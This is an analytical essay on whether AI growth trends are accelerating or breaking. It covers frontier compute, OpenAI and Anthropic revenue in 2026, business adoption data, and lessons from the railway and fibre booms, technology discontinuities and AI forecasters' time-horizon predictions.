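Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. This is somewhat faster than the fourfold growth used in earlier calculations. Part of this growth comes from longer training runs and should end soon. Runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months by around 2027, after which longer runs stop making economic sense. If nothing else changed, compute would then grow 3.6-fold a year and double every 6.5 months.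 Developers could avoid this slowdown by paying to use more chips at once.

### Who pays for the next increase

A company can spend more than it takes in for as long as investors or lenders cover the difference, as railway and telecom builders did in earlier booms. OpenAI had $10 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (凤凰网, 2026). Its operating expenses were therefore about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue.

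In the third quarter, OpenAI's costs rose by 24% from the previous quarter and its revenue by 49%. If both rates continued, revenue would overtake costs in about four quarters. But *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that revenue grew by only 18% in the second quarter. At that rate, it would never catch up with costs growing by 24%. The amount of outside money OpenAI needs therefore depends on whether the third quarter was a temporary surge or the start of a faster trend.

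Some of the outside money comes from companies that sell computing. Amazon and Alphabet both own large stakes in Anthropic and rent chips to it. Ehsan (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* that this makes it hard to tell how much cloud demand would exist without their investments.

The supply of chips sets another limit. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that OpenAI's computing power had grown about fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the stock operating at the end of that year. If they keep quadrupling while the world triples, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that they can grow only as fast as total supply. Similarly, once reinforcement learning takes up most of training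 compute, it can grow only as fast as the total.

Continuing to quadruple after that would require the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year. This spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and two more doublings would bring it to nearly 4%. Adding power and building data centres also takes time. A data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build.

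The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. Since 2024 it has kept growing, but more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year. Extending the 2023 growth rate for two years would have overestimated sales at the end of 2025 by a factor of almost six.

Spending plans in late 2026 still assumed rapid growth. Large cloud companies had been raising capital spending by about 70% a year and had told investors to expect a similar increase in 2026. By November, Anthropic had made $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About half falls due by the end of 2030, roughly $108 billion a year, while the company's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four was $68 billion. Anthropic therefore expects much higher revenue or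 much more outside finance, but the commitments don't show that it will get either.

The rental price of chips shows whether demand is outpacing supply. Todd reports that the price had been falling by about 30% a year, then rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. On the old trend it would have fallen by 11% in that time, so this left it 46% above trend. New data centres take so long to build that a one-off jump in demand could keep rents high for about two years. High rents are therefore evidence of a shortage, but they don't show whether demand is still accelerating.

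Token prices can fall while chip rents rise, because developers get more tokens out of each chip and customers switch to cheaper models. Ramp, which supplies corporate cards and tracks what its customers buy, reports in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* that the average price businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 by late summer.

### Two falls in AI shares

On 27 January 2025, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17%, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released its reasoning model R1, and DeepSeek reported that R1's base model was cheap to train. Many investors feared that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips.

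Within a year, it was clear that the fall in Nvidia's share price was a temporary shock with no visible effect on investment. Large cloud companies increased their capital spending by 70% in 2025, and the world installed 2.7 times as much new AI compute as in 2024. Nvidia's shares were back at their earlier price by June.

It is not yet clear whether the fall in technology shares in autumn 2026 was a temporary shock or a lasting break. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of mostly technology shares, dropped 5.5% on 5 November and ended the day about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and slower data centre construction after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections. The index was slightly lower still on 4 December. Investors'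 fear in January 2025 could be checked against a few quarters of spending figures, but it will take years to find out whether AI investment earns enough to repay its lenders.

Share prices are a poor measure of investment because they depend on profits expected far into the future. In a simple valuation model,

$$\text{price} = \frac{\text{next year's payout}}{r - g},$$

where $r$ is the return that investors require and $g$ the expected growth of payouts. With $r = 10\%$ and $g = 6\%$, a share costs 25 times next year's payout. If investors lower $g$ to 5%, it costs 20 times the payout. The price has fallen by a fifth, though the company has not cancelled a single order.

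Computing power also keeps growing when spending does not. By the end of 2025, companies had bought AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, three times as many as a year earlier. About 13 million of those were bought that year. Chips deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year, according to Epoch AI, so with flat spending in 2026 companies would have bought the equivalent of about another 20 million and doubled the total. A long fall in share prices can still reduce investment by making finance more expensive, but data centres take so long to build that the number in operation might not be affected until 2028.

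### When a changing mix looks like acceleration

Revenue growth for a whole industry can speed up even if no company is growing faster than before. Suppose one company grows tenfold a year and the rest grow 3.5-fold. If the fast company has a share $w$ of revenue at the start of the year, total revenue grows by a factor of

$$G = 10w + 3.5(1-w).$$

The fast company's share rises every year, so the total grows faster and faster.

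| Year | Fast company's share at the start | Growth of total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4.2 times |
| 2 | 24% | 5.1 times |
| 3 | 48% | 6.6 times |

A break test on the total could show an acceleration here. The total's growth could rise to tenfold at most, and only if the fast company kept up its pace after taking over nearly the whole market.

Todd used this reasoning in spring 2026. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Todd asked whether Anthropic would keep up its pace once it had most of the revenue, or slow to OpenAI's.

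The changing mix can explain the growth in 2025 but not in early 2026. In the formula, the fast company needs an 18% share to produce growth of 4.7 times and a 69% share to produce growth of eight times. Anthropic's share was below 50% in the first quarter of 2026, since OpenAI still had the higher revenue, so Anthropic's own growth must have sped up.

### Anthropic and OpenAI through 2026

Anthropic's first-quarter revenue comes from Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, and its revenue for later quarters comes from Ehsan. OpenAI's first-quarter revenue is calculated from its 18% growth in the second quarter. Percentages are increases on the previous quarter.

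| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7bn | about $5.7bn | $10.4bn |
| Second quarter | $11.6bn (+144%) | $6.7bn (+18%) | $18.3bn (+75%) |
| Third quarter | $17.0bn (+47%) | $10.0bn (+49%) | $27.0bn (+48%) |

By the third quarter, Anthropic's growth had slowed sharply and OpenAI's had sped up, so the two companies were growing at nearly the same rate. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's recovery to new models, lower prices and agents that automate work.

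Growth of 48% in a quarter compounds to 4.8-fold a year, almost the same as the 4.7-fold growth of 2025, so the surge in early 2026 looks like a level shift so far. But one quarter is weak evidence, and Todd's totals may not cover exactly the same companies.

Year-over-year comparisons would have hidden the slowdown. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12.3 times that of a year earlier, because the comparison still included the surge. OpenAI's revenue was 2.6 times its year-earlier level, and the two companies' combined revenue was 5.2 times. Anthropic had about 26% of the combined revenue in the third quarter of 2025, and with that share the formula above also gives 5.2. The total is therefore consistent with neither company's growth having sped up, although Anthropic grew faster than the formula assumes and OpenAI grew more slowly.

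The companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes what cloud partners sell on its behalf, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales made through partners. If Anthropic's revenue were a fifth lower in both years, its growth rate would be the same, but it would make up less of the total. The total would then have grown 4.8-fold instead of 5.2-fold.

Run rates are also hard to interpret because they project a year's revenue from about a month of sales. To calculate its run rate, Anthropic multiplies usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and monthly subscriptions by 12. The result rose by at most 9% between July and the end of September, then by 14% in October alone, to $81 billion. October could be the start of another acceleration or just a strong month. Anthropic warned investors that growth in its run rate will slow, possibly sharply. Adding the $81 billion to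 a chart of quarterly revenue would create an artificial jump, because that figure covers a later period.

Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that Ramp's customers increased their spending on Anthropic's tokens by only 0.5% in October, and on OpenAI's by 2.1%. Either Anthropic's sales to other customers grew much faster, or the 28 days used to calculate its run rate were unusual.

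*Introducing the Stripe AI Index* (Tedeschi, 2026) reduces the effect of changes in the mix of businesses by comparing nearly 20,000 AI businesses on the payments platform Stripe with themselves from week to week and capping each one's weight at 5%. Their revenue rose by 103% in the year to 8 November. Over the last 13 weeks it grew at an annual rate of about 80%, down from 140% a few months earlier. Revenue at the median business rose by 41% in the year and grew steadily throughout 2026, so the typical AI business had neither the surge nor the slowdown. A reader objected that the index counts a missing payment as zero, while the median leaves that business out. Some of the slowdown could therefore come from businesses closing or leaving Stripe.

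### How adoption spreads

Adoption has a ceiling, since no more than 100% of firms can use AI. New technologies often spread along an S-curve, as the economist Zvi Griliches showed in 1957 for hybrid corn on American farms. A simple version assumes that firms learn from firms that already use the technology:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = rA\left(1 - \frac{A}{K}\right),$$

where $A$ is the share of firms that have adopted, $K$ the ceiling and $r$ the early growth rate. At first there are few users to learn from, and near the end there are few firms left to persuade. Percentage growth falls from the beginning, so a decline in it is not a sign that anything has broken. To look for a break, a forecaster can plot $\ln\big(A/(K-A)\big)$, which rises in a straight line if diffusion is steady.

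Ramp counts a business as an adopter in any month it pays for an AI product. By this measure, 45% were adopters in November 2025, 50.6% in April 2026 and 56.8% in October. The ceiling on adoption can't be determined from these data. With a ceiling of 100%, the plotted value rises by 0.045 a month in the first interval and 0.042 in the second, almost a straight line. With a ceiling of 60%, the monthly rise goes from 0.12 to 0.20, which would look like an acceleration.

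Observers saw plateaus in this series that did not last. *New Data Reveals AI Adoption In Corporate Spaces Leveling Off* (Mousicos, 2025) described one in June 2025. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025) reported no growth in November 2025, but did not declare that a bubble had popped. In August 2026 Ramp saw new adoption slowing again, but the share rose by 0.66 percentage points in September and by one point in October.

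One AI company can gain many customers without many more businesses adopting AI. The share of Ramp's business customers paying for Anthropic rose by 3.8 percentage points in April, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026), but overall AI adoption rose by only 0.2 points. Most of Anthropic's new customers must either have already been paying another AI company or have replaced businesses that stopped paying for AI.

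The set of businesses Ramp tracks also changes. VentureBeat reported more than 50,000 in May, and Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, reported more than 85,000 in October. If the added businesses were more likely to use AI than the existing ones, measured adoption would have risen even if no firm changed its behaviour. Ramp's series also misses free tools and AI features inside other software, as the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out.

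### A new survey question

Measured AI adoption among US businesses rose from about 10% to 17% when the Census Bureau changed its survey question in November 2025. The survey, which covers a representative sample of businesses, had asked whether a firm had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It now asks about use in any business function. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to the change in wording. The old question had missed uses such as marketing and accounting.

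Even two months of real growth in adoption would explain less than one point of the seven-point jump. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that adoption under the old wording grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. At 10% adoption, this is about 0.4 percentage points a month.

A forecaster could try to repair the series by multiplying the old figures by 1.7, the ratio of 17 to 10. This assumes that the two kinds of use have always grown in proportion. In Europe, where surveys ask about both, about five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it in production, so the ratio clearly varies. Asking some firms the old question and others the new one for a year would have given a better way to link the two series. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* mentions no such plan, but it does mention a Census economist who opposed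 the change because it broke the record of 2023 to 2025.

Under the new wording, growth has been steady. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), adoption stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026 and ended at 19.8%. That is a rise of nearly 3 points in about half a year, compared with about 4 points in the last full year of the old question. Percentage growth is much lower than 68%, mostly because adoption started from a higher base.

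Comparing AI adoption with firms' own plans is a way to check for a jump without extending a trend. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that about 9% of firms at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and that actual use matched the plan by the end of June. Just over 20% expected to be using it in the first half of 2026, and 19.8% were using it in early May. Neither comparison suggests that adoption surged beyond what firms had planned.

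The choice of what to count matters more than any of these changes. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but those firms employed 32% of workers, because large firms adopt AI more often. If a few very large employers start using AI, the share of workers at AI-using firms can jump while the share of firms using AI hardly changes.

### Trial and sustained use

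Neither a payment nor a survey answer shows whether a firm will keep using AI. Suppose 100 firms in a sample of 1,000 start paying in the same month, which raises adoption by ten percentage points. If 20% of those still paying cancel each month, 26 are left after six months, and the surge has mostly faded. If 2% cancel each month, 89 are left, and the surge is close to a level shift. The two cases look the same in the first month, so a forecaster needs to follow each month's new customers over time.

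JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* groups firms by the year they first appear in its data. In each group from 2019 to 2023, between 1.2% and 1.7% of firms paid for an AI tool in their first month. The share rose to 4.1% for 2024 and 6.5% for 2025. The figures come from payments, so a new survey question cannot explain the rise. They are good evidence that more firms now try AI from the start, but a first payment doesn't show that a firm kept using the tool.

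Larger commitments are better evidence of lasting use. The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in a year, though Ehsan warns that revenue tied to usage can fall as fast as it rose. The median firm in Ramp's data spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI, compared with $10,200 for the median firm in the top 1%. According to Kharazian, 1% of these businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from the whole group. If that 1% stopped paying, adoption would fall by one percentage point at most, but the two companies would lose 80% of that revenue.

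Spending can also stay flat while use grows. Total AI spending by Ramp's customers rose by 1.65% in October, but the average price per token fell by 21% over about a month. If the price cut applied to everything they bought, they used about 29% more tokens.

The newest spending figures are often incomplete. Ramp reported that monthly spending per employee at the top 1% of firms fell by 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. But its first estimate for July was about $7,400, which it raised when late transactions arrived. Compared with that first estimate, August was down by less than 3%. Much of the reported fall may therefore come from comparing a complete month with an incomplete one.

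## What past technology booms and long trend records show

The surge in AI spending is only a few years old, and nobody knows yet how it will end. Older booms have ended, so historians know what investors paid, what companies built and how much customers used it afterwards.

### British railways in the 1840s

The British Parliament authorised 91 miles of new railway in 1843, 2,700 in 1845, 4,538 in 1846 and only 8 in 1850. These figures come from *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010), a history of the Railway Mania. Spending on railway construction peaked in 1847 at 7.3% of the country's output.

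| | 1845 | 1847 | 1850 | 1855 | 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in the year | £13.1m | £43.9m | £13.1m | £11.3m | £10.9m |
| Miles in service | 2,441 | 3,945 | 6,621 | 8,280 | 10,433 |
| Revenue | £6.1m | £8.4m | £12.7m | £20.5m | £26.4m |
| Revenue per mile | £2,499 | £2,129 | £1,918 | £2,476 | £2,530 |

Railway share prices peaked in mid-1845 and then fell for about four years, according to *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012). Yet yearly investment more than tripled between 1845 and 1847. Investors typically paid a small deposit on each share, and the company called for the rest as construction went on. Once shareholders had spent most of the money, they preferred finishing a line and earning a little to abandoning it and getting nothing.

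New investment eventually fell by 70% between 1847 and 1850. It then settled at around £10 million a year, still twice its level before the boom.

Railway use never collapsed. Revenue grew every year from 1843 to 1857, but for several years the network grew faster, so revenue per mile fell by 27% between 1845 and 1848 and did not regain its 1845 level until 1856. In 1850, revenue was 5.2% of the capital invested, so even with no running costs the railways could not have made the 10% profits investors had hoped for that year.

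Whether the boom appears to have permanently lengthened the network depends on which earlier trend it is compared with. From 1840 to 1845 the network grew by about 10% a year. Extending that trend gives 3,980 miles in 1850, and the actual network was 66% longer. By 1860 the same trend reaches 10,560 miles, almost exactly the actual length, so the boom looks as if it only made construction happen sooner. But the 10% rate includes lines that opened around 1840, many of which came from an earlier boom. In the quieter years from 1842 to 1844 the network grew by only 5% a year. Extending that trend gives 4,870 miles in 1860, less than half the actual length, which makes the boom look like a lasting rise.

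The earlier boom, in the mid-1830s, was about half as large. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes it as wildly speculative but profitable for investors. Share prices fell early on, but construction continued, and the finished lines returned more than government bonds. Investors in the 1840s knew this history and expected it to repeat.

Most supporters and opponents of the railway boom were roughly right about the eventual size of Britain's network. They thought the country would need 20,000 to 30,000 miles of railway, and disagreed only about how quickly to build it. The network reached about 20,000 miles around 1920.

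### Fibre and the 100-day doubling time

Odlyzko estimates that companies spent on the order of $100 billion on new long-distance fibre-optic networks in the United States in the late 1990s. The Nasdaq Composite then fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Carriers sharply cut their equipment orders, and several went bankrupt, including WorldCom, which owned the internet backbone company UUNET. The fibre stayed in the ground, and internet traffic kept growing. Cables from 1999 remained useful for many years because new equipment at the ends of a cable lets the same fibre carry more data.

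The case for building so much fibre rested largely on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or every three or four months. Doubling every 100 days means nearly 13-fold growth a year. Reed Hundt, a former head of the US telecoms regulator, wrote that data traffic in 1999 was doubling every 90 days. In 2000 the head of Level 3, a fibre company, cited the claim to financial analysts as proof that supply could not meet demand within the next few years.

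The claim had been true for a short time. Odlyzko reports in *Internet growth* that US backbone traffic doubled about once a year in the early 1990s, every three or four months during 1995 and 1996, and about once a year again from early 1997. The likely cause of the spurt was the arrival of the web and graphical browsers, which could happen only once.

People dropped the claim's qualifications when they repeated it. Odlyzko (2010), in *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, traces the claim to a US Commerce Department paper of April 1998. That paper attributed the figure to UUNET and cited a paper from the software company Inktomi, which named UUNET's Mike O'Dell as the source. But Odlyzko adds that O'Dell and a colleague had mostly been talking about the capacity of UUNET's own network. In the same discussion, Yu (2010) remembered the claim as being about UUNET's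 traffic over a particular period. In both accounts, the claim described only UUNET, but readers applied it to the whole internet.

Simple arithmetic would have exposed the error. Doubling every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000 would have multiplied traffic by almost 17 million. Odlyzko calculates that each of 500 million users would then have needed about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most users had modems with a top speed of 28,000 bits per second, and they were online for less than an hour a day.

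Backbone traffic grew from about 16 terabytes a month in December 1994 to about 1,500 in December 1996. The table shows what a forecaster could have predicted for December 2000 from these two figures.

| Assumption | Terabytes a month in December 2000 |
|---|---|
| Return to the trend from before 1995 | 1,000 |
| The jump lasts, then traffic doubles once a year | 24,000 |
| Traffic keeps doubling every 100 days | 38 million |
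| Estimated actual traffic | 20,000–35,000 |

The surge was a level shift, so a forecast that ignored it would have been too low by a factor of at least 19, and one that extrapolated it would have been too high by a factor of more than a thousand. Part of the jump may be a measurement artefact. The US National Science Foundation funded the backbone until the end of 1994 and measured its traffic well, but most of the commercial providers that took over kept their figures secret. Odlyzko therefore counts any growth between 70% and 150% a year as doubling.

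Network capacity grew faster than traffic, so it was a poor guide to demand. Odlyzko had detailed records for the link between the United States and SWITCH, the Swiss academic network. Between May 1996 and February 2001, its traffic grew by 88% a year and its capacity by 165%. In total, traffic rose about 20-fold and capacity about 100-fold, leaving the link about a fifth as full as it had been at the start. When SWITCH tripled the capacity of the congested link in late 1998, traffic growth sped up only briefly.

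### The hype cycle

The consulting firm Gartner has drawn a general curve for technology booms since 1995. In *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, Linden and Fenn (2003) explain that a new technology's visibility rises to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climbs more slowly to a plateau. The plateau starts when about 30% of the intended users have adopted the technology. Linden and Fenn expect most technologies to follow this path because "the invariant in the equation is people, not the technology". The full cycle usually takes five to eight years.

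The claim is hard to test for two reasons. Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve by consensus, so the positions are judgements. Linden and Fenn also list so many exceptions that almost any history would fit. "Fast-track" technologies skip the peak and the trough, "ghost" technologies stay in the trough for years, and others become extinct. Linden and Fenn class AI as a "phoenix", which passes through enthusiasm and disappointment repeatedly.

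Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, studied Gartner's energy charts from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. They compared the charts with counts of news articles and web searches for three of the technologies: tidal power, photovoltaics and a type of coal plant. They strongly criticised Gartner's method and urged the firm to base it on an explicit mathematical model.

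In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016), the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviews Gartner's charts of emerging technologies. He notes that the first chart included object-oriented programming, which became ubiquitous, and "emergent computing", which vanished. *Worth Reading* (2020) summarises the main findings: many technologies die, and major ones became mainstream before anyone noticed them. *The Economist* estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies follow the whole hype-cycle curve, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never come out.

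Gartner (2026) still publishes a hype cycle for AI. The early part of the curve tracks attention, so even if AI followed it, we would learn little about capability. News coverage could fall by half while models kept improving at the same rate.

### Installation and deployment

The economist Carlota Perez's *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) describes five technological revolutions since 1771, each lasting roughly half a century. In her theory, each revolution begins with an installation period, when investors pour money into a new technology and its infrastructure until a frenzy ends in a crash. A turning point follows, in which governments and companies change their rules and institutions. Then, in the deployment period, established firms spread the technology through the rest of the economy, and growth is steadier.

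On this theory, a collapse in share prices is a normal stage, and the main benefits come later. British output fits this pattern fairly well. Measured in the prices of the time, it rose by only 5% between 1840 and 1850, then by 43% in the following decade. But historians have argued since the 1850s about how much of that growth came from railways.

Odlyzko argues that the book's failure to mention the boom of the 1830s, along with its account of the 1840s, calls parts of the theory into question. According to Odlyzko, Britain had a third railway boom in the 1860s, with about as much real investment as the second. Three booms in about thirty years, one of them profitable for investors, are hard to fit into a theory with a single frenzy and a single crash.

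Perez's theory also gives conflicting forecasts for AI. She dates the start of the information revolution to 1971. If AI is part of that revolution's deployment phase, the frenzy ended in 2000 and steady growth should follow. If AI is a new revolution, it is still in its installation phase, and a crash lies ahead.

### When AI funding reversed

AI has had two downturns, known as AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report for the British government, which then ended most of its support for AI research at universities. DARPA, the US defence research agency, also cut its AI funding in the mid-1970s.

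Money returned in the 1980s, when companies bought expert systems (programs that apply rules written by hand) and specialised computers to run them. The market for those computers collapsed in 1987, and DARPA cut AI funding further. In both downturns, the technology had done far less than its backers promised.

Funding for AI as a whole eventually recovered, but mostly for different methods. In 2003, Linden and Fenn listed expert systems among the AI technologies that had ended up in niches. The downturn was therefore temporary for the field but lasting for expert systems, the method that had attracted the money.

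### Jumps in long performance records

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in measures of technological progress, such as speed and height. The research group asked for examples on Facebook, Quora and elsewhere, and received about ninety suggestions (AI Impacts, 2019). It then looked for quantities with usable data and ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas, from ship size to the temperature of superconductors.

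They measured each jump by how many years early it arrived. Suppose a quantity had been growing by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention takes it to 800. The jump is

$$\frac{800-600}{2} - 5 = 95 \text{ years}.$$

They counted jumps of at least 10 years as discontinuities and jumps of at least 100 years as large ones. They called a discontinuity robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new point plainly broke from it.

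| | At least 10 years | At least 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 |
| Robust discontinuities | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with a discontinuity | 20 of 38 | 15 of 38 |
| Trends with a robust discontinuity | 16 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

Only ten events caused the 14 large, robust discontinuities. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was 351 years ahead of the trend in how fast a military load could cross the ocean. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but this did not affect the crossing speed until one could fly that far. A benchmark that gives no credit for partly finished work could jump for the same reason.

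AI Impacts calls its figures a loose upper bound on how common discontinuities are, because it chose trends that looked likely to contain them. Even so, 18 of the 38 trends had none. Chess programs' ratings had none between 1984 and 2018, a period that includes the second AI winter. The total capacity of transatlantic cables also had none between 1956 and 2018, although that period includes the telecoms boom.

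The size of a discontinuity also depends on which curve the analyst extends. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. The ship was a commercial failure, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger one. A record can therefore stay far above its old trend long after the project that set it has failed.

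For forecasters, the more useful question is what happened to growth afterwards. Some of the changes were very large:

- Land speed records rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year before jet-propelled cars and by 164 afterwards.
- Airspeed records went from gaining 16 miles per hour a year to gaining 129 after a flight in 1956.
- The doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43 after the invention of printing.

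In a quick count, the researchers found that growth changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. That is 14 of the 20 trends with discontinuities, while at most one of the other 18 trends had a sharp change in growth. This suggests that a forecaster who sees a jump should take the possibility of faster growth more seriously.

Part of this link may come from sparse data. Suppose a quantity's growth speeds up from 1 unit a year to 10, but it is measured only every five years. By the first measurement after the change, it has grown 50 units, which would have taken 50 years at the old rate. That counts as a 45-year discontinuity even though the quantity never jumped. The count also covers trends, not individual jumps. One measure of warship size had 11 discontinuities, which cannot all have begun a new growth rate.

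The thresholds in the AI Impacts study are far too high for AI. If time horizons double every 7 months, ten years of progress is 17 doublings, or more than a 100,000-fold increase. Claude Mythos Preview was about four months ahead of Anthropic's trend. The study would not have counted a jump that small, so its figures provide no base rate for the jumps that AI forecasters argue about.

Discontinuities also seem to be more common in product features than in measures closer to a product's purpose. Trends in features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while trends in measures closer to purpose, such as the cotton one person could clean in a day, averaged 0.3. This is one reason to expect more jumps in single benchmarks than in broad measures of useful work, but the study included only six trends in measures closer to purpose.

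### A break with a known physical cause

Computer chips provide a rare case in which engineers knew why a trend had ended. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described how to make transistors smaller without making chips hotter. The power that a transistor uses for switching is proportional to

$$P \propto C V^2 f,$$

where $C$ is its capacitance, $V$ the voltage and $f$ the clock frequency. If engineers shrink the transistor's dimensions and the voltage by a factor $k$, then $C$ and $V$ both fall by $k$ and $f$ can rise by $k$. Power per transistor falls by $k^2$. The transistor's area also falls by $k^2$, so the heat from each square millimetre stays the same.

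This rule, known as Dennard scaling, allowed clock speeds to rise for decades. The speed of Intel's processors rose from 33 megahertz in 1990 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, or by nearly 40% a year. Another twenty years of such growth would have brought it to almost 3,000 gigahertz, but the fastest desktop processors of 2024 ran at about 6 gigahertz.

The break was caused by leakage, the small current that flows through a transistor even when it is off. Leakage grows about tenfold for every 60 to 100 millivolts that engineers cut from the voltage at which the transistor switches on, so by the mid-2000s they could hardly lower the voltage any further. If $V$ stays fixed, a smaller and faster transistor uses as much power as the old one, while $k^2$ times as many fit into the same area. With $k = 1.4$, the heat per square millimetre roughly doubles in each generation.

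In 2005, a forecaster who had only data on processor clock speeds would have seen a plateau of about a year, which is too short for any statistical test for a lasting break. The physics of current leakage in transistors gave a much better reason to think the plateau would last, because it ruled out a return to the old method of raising clock speeds.

The break did not spread to computing as a whole. Transistors kept shrinking, and designers put several processors on each chip. Work that can be split into parallel parts, such as training neural networks on graphics chips, kept getting faster. Similarly, the limit on cheap growth in reinforcement learning did not stop overall AI progress.

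### Famous cases and small samples

Historians write more about booms that ended in disaster than about investment that grew quickly and paid off. Odlyzko found that economists had largely neglected the profitable railway boom of the 1830s, though it was enormous. Any list of well-known booms therefore probably exaggerates how often booms fail.

The samples are also tiny. Investors lost a great deal of money in two of three booms: the railway booms of the 1830s and 1840s and the telecoms boom. If these were three random, independent draws, and every failure rate had seemed equally likely beforehand, the 90% interval for the failure rate would be 25% to 90%. The booms were not even independent, because the success of the first railway boom encouraged the second.

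The mechanisms seen in past booms apply to AI better than the frequencies do. Large construction projects take years, so spending can keep rising after share prices fall, as British railway spending did for two years after mid-1845. AI companies have also made multi-year commitments, although they can renegotiate or default. A growth rate that held only briefly can also become widely believed once people forget which company and period it described, as happened with UUNET's internet traffic growth.

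An AI crash may leave less of value behind than past crashes did, because AI chips lose their value faster than railway track or fibre. If performance per dollar keeps improving at the current 49% a year, a chip bought in five years will do about seven times as much work for the same money. British railways could wait until 1856 for revenue per mile to recover, but the owner of an AI data centre left idle for as long would have to replace most of its equipment.

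## How AI forecasters fared when trends jumped

Several AI forecasters published dated predictions in 2025 and 2026. We can work out whether each forecaster kept the long-run growth rate, switched to the recent one or blended the two, and then compare their predictions with what happened.

### The jump that did not come in 2025

Ryan Greenblatt had thought there were good arguments for very fast progress in 2025 because developers were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning. Such progress might have led to a time horizon of 8 hours by August, but GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, but there had been no very large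 jump, and Greenblatt now thought further large jumps less likely.

The table projects GPT-5's horizon forward at each of these doubling times. The projections start at 3.5 hours, its horizon on METR's later task suite, so that the old and new scores are comparable.

| Doubling time | November 2025 | February 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 5.1 hours | 6.5 hours | 7.9 hours |
| 185 days | 5.3 hours | 7.0 hours | 8.8 hours |
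| 135 days | 6.2 hours | 9.0 hours | 12 hours |
| METR's estimate | 5.3 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) | about 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | at least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) |

In November 2025, the 185-day rate looked exactly right and the 135-day rate looked too fast. Ten weeks later, all three rates were too slow, and the fastest was the closest. But if the public tasks are excluded, the estimate for Opus 4.6 is on the 185-day line.

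The change of task suite also makes the August forecast look worse than it was. Someone who started from 2 hours 17 minutes and assumed a doubling every 135 days would have predicted 5.8 hours for February. Measured in doublings, about 60% of the gap between that prediction and 12 hours comes from METR's new tasks.

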